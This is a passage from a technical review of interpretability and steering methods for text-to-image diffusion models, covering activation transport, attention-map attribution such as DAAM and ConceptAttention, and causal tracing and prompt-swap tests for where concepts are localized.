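*Measured Sliders* (2026) defines a slider by measurements on the finished image, including some that must stay constant. This avoids some of the vagueness of describing the slider in words.

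### Moving activations from one distribution to another

Activation transport returns to editing activations. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, point out that an ordinary steering vector moves the average of a set of activations but leaves their spread alone. Their method adjusts both. For each neuron, it collects activations on source prompts, such as plain captions, and on target prompts, such as the same captions with "cyberpunk" tags. It sorts both lists, pairs the smallest with the smallest and so on, and fits a straight line:

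T(a) = ω · a + β

ω = Σ (a − mean a)(b − mean b) / Σ (a − mean a)²,  β = mean b − ω · mean a

Suppose a neuron has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on the source prompts and 9, 5 and 7 on the target prompts. Sorting the second list gives 5, 7 and 9. The means are 2 and 7, so ω = (2 + 0 + 2) / (1 + 0 + 1) = 2 and β = 7 − 2 · 2 = 3. The map sends 1, 2 and 3 to exactly 5, 7 and 9. An ordinary steering vector would add 5 to each and give 6, 7 and 8, which has the right average but too little spread. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the target's squared deviations instead, which would give ω = 0.5 here and wouldn't minimise the error.)

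A user can apply any fraction λ of the map:

new activation = (1 − λ) · a + λ · T(a)

With λ = 0.5, an activation of 3 becomes 0.5 · 3 + 0.5 · 9 = 6. Rodríguez and colleagues fit the maps layer by layer, running the model with the earlier maps already in place. When removing a concept, they don't change activations outside the range of the source examples, where the line is least reliable.

The method was tested on two autoregressive language models and two image models, the U-Net of Stable Diffusion XL and the transformer Flux Schnell. The table gives results at λ = 1. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is included to detect damage to the language models' general abilities.

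| Model | What was measured | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Toxic continuations | 4.2% | 0.6% | MMLU falls from 53.1 to 51.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Toxic continuations | 5.8% | 1.4% | MMLU falls from 65.3 to 64.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 21.1% | 26.0% | MMLU falls from 53.1 to 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct answers on TruthfulQA | 25.5% | 33.2% | MMLU falls from 65.4 to 64.8 |
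| Stable Diffusion XL | Pictures showing the chosen style | about 12% | about 95% | Keeps about 80% of the similarity to the prompt |

Adding a style is a different task from making answers more truthful, so the image result can look far more impressive without showing that the method works better on images. A closer comparison is an experiment in which Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma write about one of seven chosen concepts. At λ near 1, the concept appeared in a median of 87% of the generated sentences. The method therefore seems to work about equally well on text and pictures when the tasks are similar. It had much less effect on truthfulness, which is closer to what safety researchers want to control.

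In Flux, too, the style was strongest at λ = 1. An older method, ITI-C, needed a strength of 1 on Flux, 2 on Stable Diffusion XL, and 3 or 8 to reduce toxicity, depending on the language model. A strength setting that works across such different models is useful in practice. The evidence that adjusting the spread helps is more mixed. A version that shifted only the average reduced toxicity just as well, to 0.5% in Gemma and 1.4% in Llama, but it worked best at a strength of about 2.5 when adding concepts to Gemma's text.

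Activation transport can also remove objects. Image models tend to draw a pink elephant even when the prompt describes one as missing. Rodríguez and colleagues fitted a map from prompts with the elephant to prompts without it, and the elephant gradually disappeared as they raised λ. However, *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) tested a related method on Flux Schnell and found that pictures matched their original prompts less closely as the style grew stronger.

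### Fitting all the layers together

Activation transport never corrects an early map for its effects on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, LinEAS, which trains all the maps together. Its loss sums the squared differences between the sorted steered activations and the sorted target activations over every layer and neuron. An optional penalty pushes most maps back to ω = 1 and β = 0, where they leave activations unchanged.

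Using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, LinEAS cut toxic continuations in Gemma 2 2B from 4.0% to 0.7%, while activation transport cut them to 1.6%. LinEAS did slightly better than activation transport on two Qwen models and no better on DeepSeek-7B. It took 564 seconds to fit, compared with 16 for activation transport. In Qwen-7B, the penalty could switch off about 99% of the maps without losing the reduction in toxicity, and the MMLU score improved. This is closer to interpretability than a slider is, because it identifies a small set of neurons that are enough to change the behaviour.

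LinEAS maps also combine better than activation transport maps. When Rodríguez and colleagues applied LinEAS maps for two concepts, such as "night" and "elephant", to Gemma, both concepts appeared in 19% of the texts, compared with 1.3% for activation transport. Asking for both in the prompt gave 17%.

For pictures, the automatic style score rose only from 0.29 to 0.30, but ten people who made 1,000 choices in total preferred LinEAS 63% of the time. The remaining choices were split between activation transport and ITI-C. DMD2, the image model in this test, generated each picture in one denoising step, and the image models in the earlier activation transport tests used four. Neither experiment shows how well these maps would work over the dozens of steps that many diffusion models take.

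## Can attention maps show which word produced which part of an image?

Attention maps usually show where the object named by a word appears in an image, but they are much weaker evidence that the word produced that part of the image. A map for "cat" can trace a cat's outline even if most of the information the network used to generate the cat came from other tokens, and the map for a word that had no effect on the image still highlights something. Newer models such as Flux use joint attention, which makes the maps even harder to interpret.

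### How an image position reads the prompt

Each cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion turns every image position into a vector called a query, and every prompt token into two vectors, a key and a value. The query and the key determine how much the position takes from the token, and the value is what it takes:

M = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d),  output = M V

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key, and the softmax turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a position scores 2 for "monkey", 1 for "hat" and 0 for "with". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position receives 0.67 times the value of "monkey", plus 0.24 times the value of "hat" and 0.09 times the value of "with".

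The attention map for "monkey" is the grid of that word's weights over all image positions. Each layer has several heads, which compute these weights in parallel with their own matrices, so one word has a separate map for every head in every layer at every timestep.

### DAAM

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, combined all these maps into one picture per word. Their method, DAAM, has four steps:

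1. Collect the word's weights from every cross-attention layer, head and timestep.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the picture, because the deeper layers work on coarser grids.
3. Add the enlarged maps together.
4. Keep the pixels whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total.

If the highest total is 50 and τ = 0.4, every pixel with a total of 20 or more counts as belonging to the word.

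Tang and colleagues gave up on tracing a word's influence by changing the input slightly and seeing which pixels changed. This would be more direct than using attention maps, but even minor changes to the input produced very different pictures.

*What the DAAM: Interpreting Stable Diffusion Using Cross Attention* tests DAAM on 200 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion 2.0, 100 from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with the nouns swapped around. It compares the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the named objects. The score is the area where map and outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover. If a map covers 100 pixels, the object covers 80 and they share 60, the score is 60 / 120, or 50%. The table gives average scores, with τ = 0.4 for DAAM.

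| Method | 80 common object types | All nouns | All nouns, swapped captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole picture | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.3 |
| STEGO, which learns without labels | 35.8 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.7 | 58.3 |
| Mask2Former, which learns from labelled outlines | 84.0 | 32.5 | 36.7 |
| CLIPSeg, which learns from labelled phrases | 78.6 | 71.6 | 70.9 |

DAAM outlines objects well for a method that wasn't trained to do so, although it has an advantage over STEGO because it is given the words to locate. The swapped captions barely lower its score, so it doesn't depend on familiar scenes. However, Tang and colleagues outlined only the objects that appeared in the pictures, so the test leaves out any word whose object the model failed to draw.

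For words that have no clear outline, such as "running", Tang and colleagues asked crowdworkers how well the highlighted area reflected the word. Nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". They present this as evidence that the maps are plausible. A plausible map is not necessarily faithful, because it may not mark the places where the word actually affected the picture.

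### Giraffes, zebras and rusty shovels

Tang and colleagues also used DAAM to study two common failures. They generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra" or "a cake and a bus". Both objects appeared in 52% of the pictures when they were of the same kind, like the giraffe and the zebra, and in 61% when they weren't. The two words' maps also overlapped about twice as much for objects of the same kind (47% compared with 23%).

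Overlap predicted failure well. Both objects appeared in more than 70% of the pictures where the maps overlapped little, but in at most 36% of those where they overlapped heavily. This doesn't show which caused the other. If the model draws only one animal, both words' maps will probably highlight it, whatever made the other animal disappear.

Adjectives affect parts of the image outside the object they describe. In "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" covered much of the picture, and the shed looked dirty. When Tang and colleagues replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" and kept all the attention maps from the first picture, the shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel.

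This experiment keeps M in the formula above fixed and changes only V. The new adjective could have affected the shed through its own broad map or through the word "shed", because the text encoder mixes information between words before they reach the U-Net. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", where the vector for "cat" already contains information from "blue". High attention to "shed" can therefore add the look of "wooden" to the image, and someone reading the map would attribute that look entirely to "shed".

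### Changing the attention changes the picture

Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, showed that attention maps help to determine the layout of a picture. They worked with Imagen, a Google model with a U-Net. Changing one word of a prompt usually gives a completely different picture, even from the same starting noise. To avoid this, they ran the old and new prompts side by side from the same noise and, at each step, copied the old prompt's maps into the new prompt's run:

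output for the new prompt = M_old · V_new

Changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" this way kept the cake's shape and position but turned the lemons in the background into pumpkins.

Copying only the map for the word "butterfly" kept the butterfly the same while everything around it changed. Multiplying one word's map by a number between −2 and 2 strengthened or weakened that word's effect, for example making a ball more or less fluffy.

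The maps contain information about an object's shape as well as its position. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt and copied the maps from the original image at every step, the model still drew a bicycle. When they copied the maps for only some of the steps, the model drew a car with its own shape. All these results are example pictures without measurements, but the effects are large and easy to see.

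Attend-and-Excite changes the maps indirectly. Stable Diffusion often leaves out one of the subjects in a prompt, for instance drawing the yellow bowl but no blue cat. Chefer and colleagues average the maps from the 16-by-16 layers, smooth the map for each subject, and calculate

loss = max over subjects of (1 − highest value in the subject's map)

If the highest attention value is 0.9 for "bowl" and 0.3 for "cat", the loss is 0.7, all of it from "cat". The method then shifts the noisy image slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so that some position attends more to "cat". It does this during the first half of the 50 denoising steps. At three of those steps, it repeats the shift until every subject reaches a minimum value, which rises from 0.05 at the first of the three to 0.8 at the last.

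In a user study, 65 people chose which of four methods produced the image that best matched each prompt. For prompts with two animals, they picked Attend-and-Excite 91% of the time and plain Stable Diffusion 2%. For prompts with an animal and an object, or with two objects, they picked Attend-and-Excite about 77% of the time.

### How much do these edits prove?

The experiments by Hertz and colleagues show that cross-attention has a causal role, which many interpretability methods never establish, but they don't show that a DAAM map is faithful. Hertz and colleagues copied each head's map separately and averaged the maps only for display. The full set of maps can control the layout even if their sum misrepresents what a word did.

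Attend-and-Excite is weaker evidence because it edits the noisy image, not the attention. That changes every activation in the network, so we can't attribute the missing cat's reappearance to attention alone. Chefer and colleagues smooth the maps because they found that a single position with high attention may contain only a fragment of the subject, such as the silhouette of an animal's body part.

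They also found that in one case, when Stable Diffusion left a frog out of a picture, the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant regions, which they call "misleading and inaccurate". DAAM always highlights some pixels, even for a word that had no effect, because its threshold is a fraction of that word's own highest total.

DAAM sums a word's attention maps over all steps, which hides how they change during generation. Those changes may give early warning of a poor image. *Diffusion Probe* (2026) reports that in Flux, the maps of objects that the model draws well soon become compact and stable, while other maps spread over irrelevant regions or shift from step to step. It uses the early maps to predict the quality of the finished image. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) also keeps the steps separate, which lets a user see two words compete for the same region.

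Adding up the heads is also questionable, because a method like DAAM would count them all equally, while their effects on the image can differ greatly. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) removed attention to particular words one head at a time in a diffusion transformer that still has cross-attention. Cutting one head off from the words for spatial relations lowered the share of pictures with the right arrangement from 67% to 33%. Cutting a different head off from the words for shapes lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The same cuts in other heads had almost no effect.

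The two heads also worked in sequence. The relation head marked certain image positions, and these marks determined which positions attended to "square" in the shape head. The map for "square" therefore depended on how the network had already processed the relation word.

One response is to build maps from only the relevant attention heads, which *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) does by scoring how relevant each head is to a type of concept. But an effect can be spread over many heads, as *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) found by weakening individual heads in cases where one concept in a prompt crowded out another.

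### What joint attention breaks

Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use joint attention, which puts text and image tokens in one sequence, so they have no separate cross-attention layers to collect maps from. In the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3, the sequence has 4,096 image positions and 333 text tokens, so each attention map is a 4,429 by 4,429 grid (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing*). The grid has four blocks: image positions attending to the image, image positions attending to text, text attending to the image, and text attending to text.

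The usual workaround is to cut out the block in which image positions attend to text and treat it as cross-attention, as *ELBO-T2IAlign* (2025) does. But the weights in this block differ from cross-attention weights because all the tokens share one softmax. Suppose an image position scores 2 for "cat" and 0 for "sky". With cross-attention to these two words alone, "cat" gets a weight of 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. With joint attention, the denominator also includes the exponentials for all the image positions. If these add up to 30, "cat" gets 0.19, and if they add up to 5, it gets 0.55. So one part of the map can be nearly three times as bright as another with the same scores for "cat", only because its positions attend less to the rest of the image.

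Joint attention also changes the text tokens in every block, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) describes, whereas every cross-attention layer in a U-Net reads the same text vectors. By the fifteenth block, the map for "cat" is computed from a vector that started as "cat" but has since been changed. It is less clear how much the vector has changed. Shin and colleagues found that when text tokens attend to text, each attends mostly to itself, and argue that this and other features of the network keep each token distinct.

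These changes broke Prompt-to-Prompt. Copying the whole attention map also copies the old prompt's pattern of attention among text tokens and applies it to the new prompt's values. In Flux, this made pictures drift when the two prompts were very different. Shin and colleagues fixed this by copying only the queries and keys of the image positions for the first 20% of the steps. This preserves the layout, but most of the control now comes from the image's attention to itself rather than from the words.

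They also found that the maps became noisier as the models grew. To get usable masks, they compared each block's maps with the output of a separate segmentation model on 100 prompts, kept the five blocks that matched best and smoothed the result. This is reasonable for editing but circular as an interpretability method, because choosing the blocks whose maps best match the objects guarantees neat maps, whether or not those blocks produced the objects.

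In newer models, attention can cover more than the text and a single image. According to *MorphSIG* (2026), FLUX.2 puts reference images in the same sequence as the text and the noisy image. Image-to-video models attend across frames as well as to text. In these models, a word could affect the first frame, which then affects the other frames through attention between them. A map of the attention weights on that word would not show this indirect effect.

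### ConceptAttention

*ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) gets much cleaner maps from Flux by adding tokens for the concepts a user wants to find, such as "cat", "grass" and "sky". These tokens take information from the image but pass none back to the image or the prompt, so the picture doesn't change.

The concept tokens start as the text encoder's vectors for the words. In each layer, they go through the same matrices that Flux uses for the prompt, which gives each one a query, a key and a value. They then attend to the image positions and to each other:

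o_c = softmax(q_c · [k_image, k_concepts]ᵀ) · [v_image, v_concepts]

The result, o_c, is the concept's attention output, a weighted sum of the value vectors of all the tokens it attended to. The layer's remaining operations then update the concept token as they would a prompt token, before it enters the next layer.

Meanwhile, each image position has its own attention output, o_x, from the model's normal run. The map compares the two outputs:

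map = softmax over concepts of (o_x · o_c)

Suppose the output at one position is (1, 0.5), the output for "cat" is (2, 0) and the output for "sky" is (0, 2). The dot products are 2 and 1, and a softmax converts them to 0.73 for "cat" and 0.27 for "sky" at that position. Helbling and colleagues average these maps over the last ten layers in which Flux keeps separate image and text streams.

An attention weight measures how much one token attends to another. A token's attention output also reflects what information the token received, so two tokens with similar outputs have received similar information, even if neither attended much to the other.

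Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs with hand-drawn outlines. They added noise to each photograph up to the middle of the noise schedule and ran it through Flux Schnell, a fast version of Flux. The table gives the same overlap score that Tang and colleagues used.

| Method | ImageNet-Segmentation | PascalVOC, one type of object | PascalVOC, several types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM on Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.6 | 45.0 | not tested |
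| DAAM on Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6 | 56.0 | 11.0 |
| Raw attention in Flux | 59.9 | 54.8 | 27.0 |
| Attention in DINO, an image-recognition model | 69.4 | 64.3 | not tested |
| ConceptAttention on Flux | 71.0 | 76.5 | 51.4 |

The comparison with DAAM changes both the method and the model, so the comparison with raw attention in Flux is fairer. The gap there is still large, especially for photographs with several types of object.

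Further tests show where the gain comes from. Using the same concept tokens but comparing values instead of outputs lowered the ImageNet score from 71.0 to 29.7. Letting the concept tokens attend only to the image lowered it to 62.0. Helbling and colleagues suggest that attending to each other helps keep the concepts distinct. Letting the tokens attend only to each other lowered the score to 34.9, so they also need to attend to the image.

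They say that raw attention in models like Flux can't produce maps for words outside the prompt, because adding a word would change the picture. Their method removes this limit. Older U-Net models already had a way around it called OVAM, which *BiasMap* (2025) describes. OVAM can make a map for any word by running a second prompt through the text encoder and comparing the second prompt's keys with the image's queries.

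ConceptAttention locates things in an image very well, but it doesn't show which word produced them. The test pictures were photographs, so no prompt had produced them. The concept tokens also can't affect the image. If the prompt is "a cat" and the user adds a concept token for "whiskers", the method may well find the whiskers even though that word was never in the prompt. Like a probe, the maps show that information about a concept is present, but not how it got there.

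The maps also depend on the list of concepts, because the weights at each position add up to 1 across the list. All the weight at a position must therefore go to concepts on the list, even if none of them fits. Helbling and colleagues include general entries such as "background" and "sky" to cover the rest of the picture.

### Do the words cause what the maps show?

*Seg4Diff* (2025) tested this more directly in Stable Diffusion 3. It blurred the attention from image positions to text in one layer at a time and generated the picture again. In most layers this changed little, but in a few the picture no longer matched the prompt. These were largely the layers whose maps followed the objects best, with the ninth layer standing out. The evidence is a set of example pictures, though. Blurring a layer also affects every word at once, so the test shows that the layer matters but not that each word's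 map is right.

The same work shows that even a token with no meaning can have a neat attention map. When the prompt consisted entirely of padding, the tokens that fill unused space, each padding token still attended to a coherent region, such as an object or part of one. These maps were good enough to compete with dedicated methods for dividing an image into regions without labels.

*Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with real prompts in Alibaba's Qwen-Image model. Qwen-Image encodes the prompt with a chat model, so every prompt ends with five formatting tokens, such as the marker that closes the user's turn. For the prompt "An apple", 23% of the attention from image positions went to these five tokens and 2% to the prompt's own words. Over 553 short prompts, the formatting tokens received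 76% of the attention that went to text. With long prompts, this share fell to 29%, but each formatting token still received about seven times as much attention as the average word.

At first these tokens contain almost nothing about the prompt. Li and colleagues replaced them with an average taken from 100 other prompts, and most pictures hardly changed. Inside the network, they become important. By swapping and blocking attention at different points, Li and colleagues traced the following route:

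1. In the first block, the image positions read the prompt's words.
2. In the second block, the formatting tokens read the object's identity from the image.
3. In later blocks, the image positions read it back from the formatting tokens.

In the later blocks, the map for "apple" would therefore miss most of what keeps the object looking like an apple. Li and colleagues found that the heads that attend most to the prompt's words had little effect. Removing a quarter of all heads, starting with those, during the later denoising steps lowered the score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures match their prompts, by only 1.4 points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model has largely settled what to draw by the later steps, so removing almost any way of reading the prompt would do less harm then.

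This route can't exist in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1, whose text encoders add no chat formatting. But the mismatch between where the prompt acts and where the maps look best may be more general. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) found in *DifFRACT* that Flux relies on the prompt in the early denoising steps and increasingly on the image itself in the later ones. Helbling and colleagues got their best maps from Flux's deeper layers and from the middle of the noise schedule, and Tang and colleagues needed every timestep for DAAM's best scores. This makes sense if an object is easier to outline once the model has mostly drawn it, since the words have already had much of their effect by then.

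Some effects of attention aren't tied to any word, so a map that assigns each region of an image to a word can't show them. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) disturbed single attention heads in Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux and used the difference between the disturbed and normal outputs to guide generation. Some heads consistently added a glow, changed the lighting or altered shapes.

A better test of a word's map would block attention to the word inside the highlighted region in one run and outside it in another, then compare both pictures with the original. If the map is faithful, blocking inside the region should change the object much more than blocking outside it. In a model like Qwen-Image, the test would also have to block attention to the formatting tokens, which could otherwise still carry the object's identity to the image.

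## Where in an image model is a concept stored?

Researchers have found small groups of layers in image models that control whether a concept, such as Van Gogh's style, appears in the picture. This does not establish that the model stores the concept in those layers. The layers differ across models and methods, and experiments on language models show that editing a layer can change a fact even when that layer has no special connection to it.

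### Corrupting the prompt and restoring one layer

Much of this work builds on causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed to find facts in language models. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the model normally and save its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
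2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run it again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but copy in one saved activation from the first run.

The tracing effect is the probability in step 3 minus the probability in step 2. If restoring one clean activation raises the probability of "Seattle" from 0.001 to 0.4, its effect is 0.399. Researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once.

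A caption has no single correct picture whose probability can be measured, so Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, measured recovery with the CLIP score between the generated picture and the original caption. For a caption such as "A bicycle in the style of Van Gogh", they added noise to the vector for the artist's name, which made Stable Diffusion ignore the style. They then generated the picture again, copying in one layer's activations from the uncorrupted run at every denoising step. If the score rose above a threshold, which they set using people's judgements of a few test pictures, they counted the layer as causal.

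### Spread over the U-Net, concentrated in the text encoder

Basu and colleagues traced objects, styles, colours and actions through 70 layers of the U-Net. Many layers could restore each attribute, especially in the expanding half, and the set of layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer restored only style, and a cross-attention layer in the middle block restored only actions. Most of the causal layers were not cross-attention layers, which surprised Basu and colleagues because the prompt enters through cross-attention.

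These results are probably better evidence of where information travels than of where the model stores it. A clean activation at a late layer reflects the computation of every earlier layer and denoising step. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole prompt instead of one name, restoring the clean activations at some layers still produced nearly the original picture, so those activations must already have contained much of it.

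The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For all four attributes, only its first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject, could restore the picture. In language models, tracing had identified MLP layers in the middle of the network.

Basu and colleagues used this result to edit the model. They changed one weight matrix W in that layer, so that its output for "Van Gogh" moved toward its output for a replacement caption. With k for the matrix's input, v for the desired output and W′ for the original weights, they minimised

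Σ ‖W k − v‖² + λ ‖W − W′‖²

The first term makes the replacement, and the second keeps W close to its original value, W′. If W were a single number, the solution would be (λW′ + vk) / (λ + k²). With W′ = 1, k = 2, v = 1 and λ = 0.1, W becomes 2.1 / 4.1, or 0.51, and the output Wk falls from 2 to 1.02, close to the target of 1.

The formula gives the new weights directly, so an edit takes less than a second, about 1,000 times faster than the retraining methods Basu and colleagues compared it with. The edits removed styles and objects about as well as those methods. They also updated facts. After an edit to "the President of the United States", the CLIP score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and the score for Joe Biden rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Editing any of the text encoder's other 11 self-attention layers in the same way had no useful effect.

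### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

A follow-up paper, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), found no such single layer in the text encoders of the newer models Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses a language model called T5. Tracing the U-Net didn't help much either, since about 5% of the layers in Stable Diffusion XL were causal and DeepFloyd had no strong causal layers.

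A different test, LocoGen, gives most cross-attention layers the full prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and gives a few adjacent layers "a painting" instead. If the style disappears, those few layers control it. LocoGen tries every group of adjacent layers to find the smallest one that removes the style. The table gives the first layer of each group it found, which had two to five layers.

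| Model | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney, a fine-tuned model with a similar architecture | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Stable Diffusion XL (70 cross-attention layers) | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt | depends on the prompt |

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures made with and without the swap and confirmed that the attribute had changed in 93% of cases.

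Tracing found cross-attention layers unimportant for style, while LocoGen found that they control it. The two methods test different things. Tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough to bring the style back while the rest of the network works from a corrupted prompt. LocoGen tests whether the style survives when a few layers lose it and the rest keep it. If the style needs a layer that can't produce it alone, LocoGen would detect that layer but tracing would miss it.

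LocoGen identifies the layers where "Van Gogh" in the prompt affects the picture. The weights that turn this information into swirling brushstrokes could be somewhere else, so LocoGen doesn't necessarily show where the style is stored.

### Scoring the blocks of a transformer

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, adapted the prompt swap to three transformers: PixArt-α, which still has cross-attention, Flux, which has joint attention, and SANA. Instead of trying every group of blocks, they first score each block by how much the concept's tokens add to the image:

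contribution = ‖ Σ over heads of (attention weight × value × output matrix) ‖

This fixes one problem with attention maps, which is that they don't show when heads cancel each other out. Suppose two heads each give "Batman" a weight of 0.5 at some image position, and their values after the output matrix are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The heads add (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their total contribution is zero. DAAM, which sums attention weights, would give a total of 1.

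Zarei and colleagues average the contribution over image positions, prompts and random seeds, then pick the highest-scoring blocks. To check the choice, they feed those blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert". In Flux, the text vectors change as they pass through the network, so the researchers run both prompts and copy the neutral run's vectors into the chosen blocks of the other run.

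Zarei and colleagues' test set covers 1,108 artists' styles and between 20 and 50 examples each of celebrities, animals, landmarks, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. In Flux, the neutral prompt removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals, which suggests information about animals enters through more blocks. An animal may also be easier to guess from the rest of the picture or prompt than a particular celebrity, though they don't test this. Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α.

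Some styles were also more localized than others. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, swapping the prompt in four of them was enough to make about 80% of the artists' styles unrecognisable. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's took about 12, which makes it hard to call localized.

The scores also only approximate what the swap measures directly. Zarei and colleagues compared the six top-scoring blocks in PixArt-α with the best run of six consecutive blocks, which they found by trying all 28 possible runs. The best run lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, and the top-scoring blocks lowered it to 0.778. Choosing blocks by score was therefore less effective, but about 28 times faster than trying every run.

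Zarei and colleagues then retrained only the chosen blocks of PixArt-α. To teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, from a few photographs, they changed nine blocks. This followed prompts better than retraining all 28 and did less damage to the model's pictures of other dogs. To remove an artist's style, they changed five. The style disappeared about as well as with full retraining, other styles suffered less, and training was 15% to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. (Whether the model has really lost a style that it no longer draws is a separate question.)

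These are useful savings, but the comparison with full retraining doesn't show that the choice of blocks mattered. Changing five blocks will usually disturb a model less than changing 28, whichever five they are. A comparison with five blocks picked at random would be more informative.

### Vital layers

Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, looked for layers that matter to the picture as a whole instead of to one concept. They generated pictures from 64 prompts with Flux, then skipped one layer at a time and measured how similar the new pictures were to the originals:

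vitality of a layer = 1 − average similarity

Skipping a single layer usually changed little. But skipping the first gave pure noise, skipping layer 18 changed the picture's structure and its subject's identity, and skipping layer 56, the last, changed texture and fine detail. The layers with high scores, which Avrahami and colleagues call vital, were scattered through the network. In a U-Net, researchers could choose layers by their place in the shrinking and expanding halves, but Flux has no such halves. *FreeFlux* similarly reports that how much a Flux layer relies on position rather than content doesn't simply follow its depth.

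Avrahami and colleagues used the vital layers to edit pictures. They generated the original and the edited picture side by side and copied image activations from the first into the second, so that the parts they didn't ask to change would stay the same. The table gives CLIP-based scores, where higher is better.

| Layers that receive the copy | Match to the new prompt | Similarity to the original | Change in the requested direction |
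|---|---|---|---|
| Vital | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Non-vital | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| All | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Copying into every layer reproduces the original image, and copying into only the non-vital layers loses too much of it. The second test is more informative than the first because it uses only layers that the method rejected.

### Finding a fact and changing it

All these studies treat a successful edit as evidence that the edited location stores the concept. Hase and colleagues tested that reasoning on 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They traced each fact, then used an editing method called ROME at various layers to replace it with a false one. If tracing found where the model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects.

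At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and editing with a corrupted prompt like the one in tracing. The relationship was strongest with the corrupted prompt, but even then the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation.

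They suggest this is because many layers could store a fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing can correctly identify where a fact travels without showing where to edit it, and a successful edit doesn't confirm the tracing.

The image studies answer this objection only in part. The best evidence is the 2023 experiment on Stable Diffusion's text encoder, where Basu and colleagues tried the same edit in the other 11 layers and it failed. In GPT-J, by contrast, ROME worked in almost every layer. But tracing picked the same layer of the text encoder for every concept, so this experiment can't be used to test whether a stronger tracing effect predicts a better edit, which is what Hase and colleagues measured.

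An edit may also fail in a layer because the edit is weak, rather than because the layer is the wrong place to edit. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in a language model, that best separated true answers from false ones. Applying simple steering vectors to these heads made the model more truthful, and applying them to random heads had much less effect, which looks like strong evidence for the location. But when they trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched training without any restriction on the heads. Editing a single head worked equally well for five of the 24 they tried at random. Similarly, where a formula fails in 11 layers of a text encoder, a better edit might still succeed.

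Basu and colleagues found layers that controlled concepts in DeepFloyd, but their weight edits in those layers didn't work. They attribute this to the editing method, which changes how the model treats the subject's last token, whereas T5 also puts information about the subject into later tokens. That explanation is reasonable, but if we don't treat a failed edit as evidence against a location, we also can't treat a successful edit as strong evidence for it.

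The prompt swaps are stronger evidence because they don't depend on finding a good weight edit. They show directly that the picture loses a style when the prompt given to certain layers no longer includes it.

### Random blocks as a control

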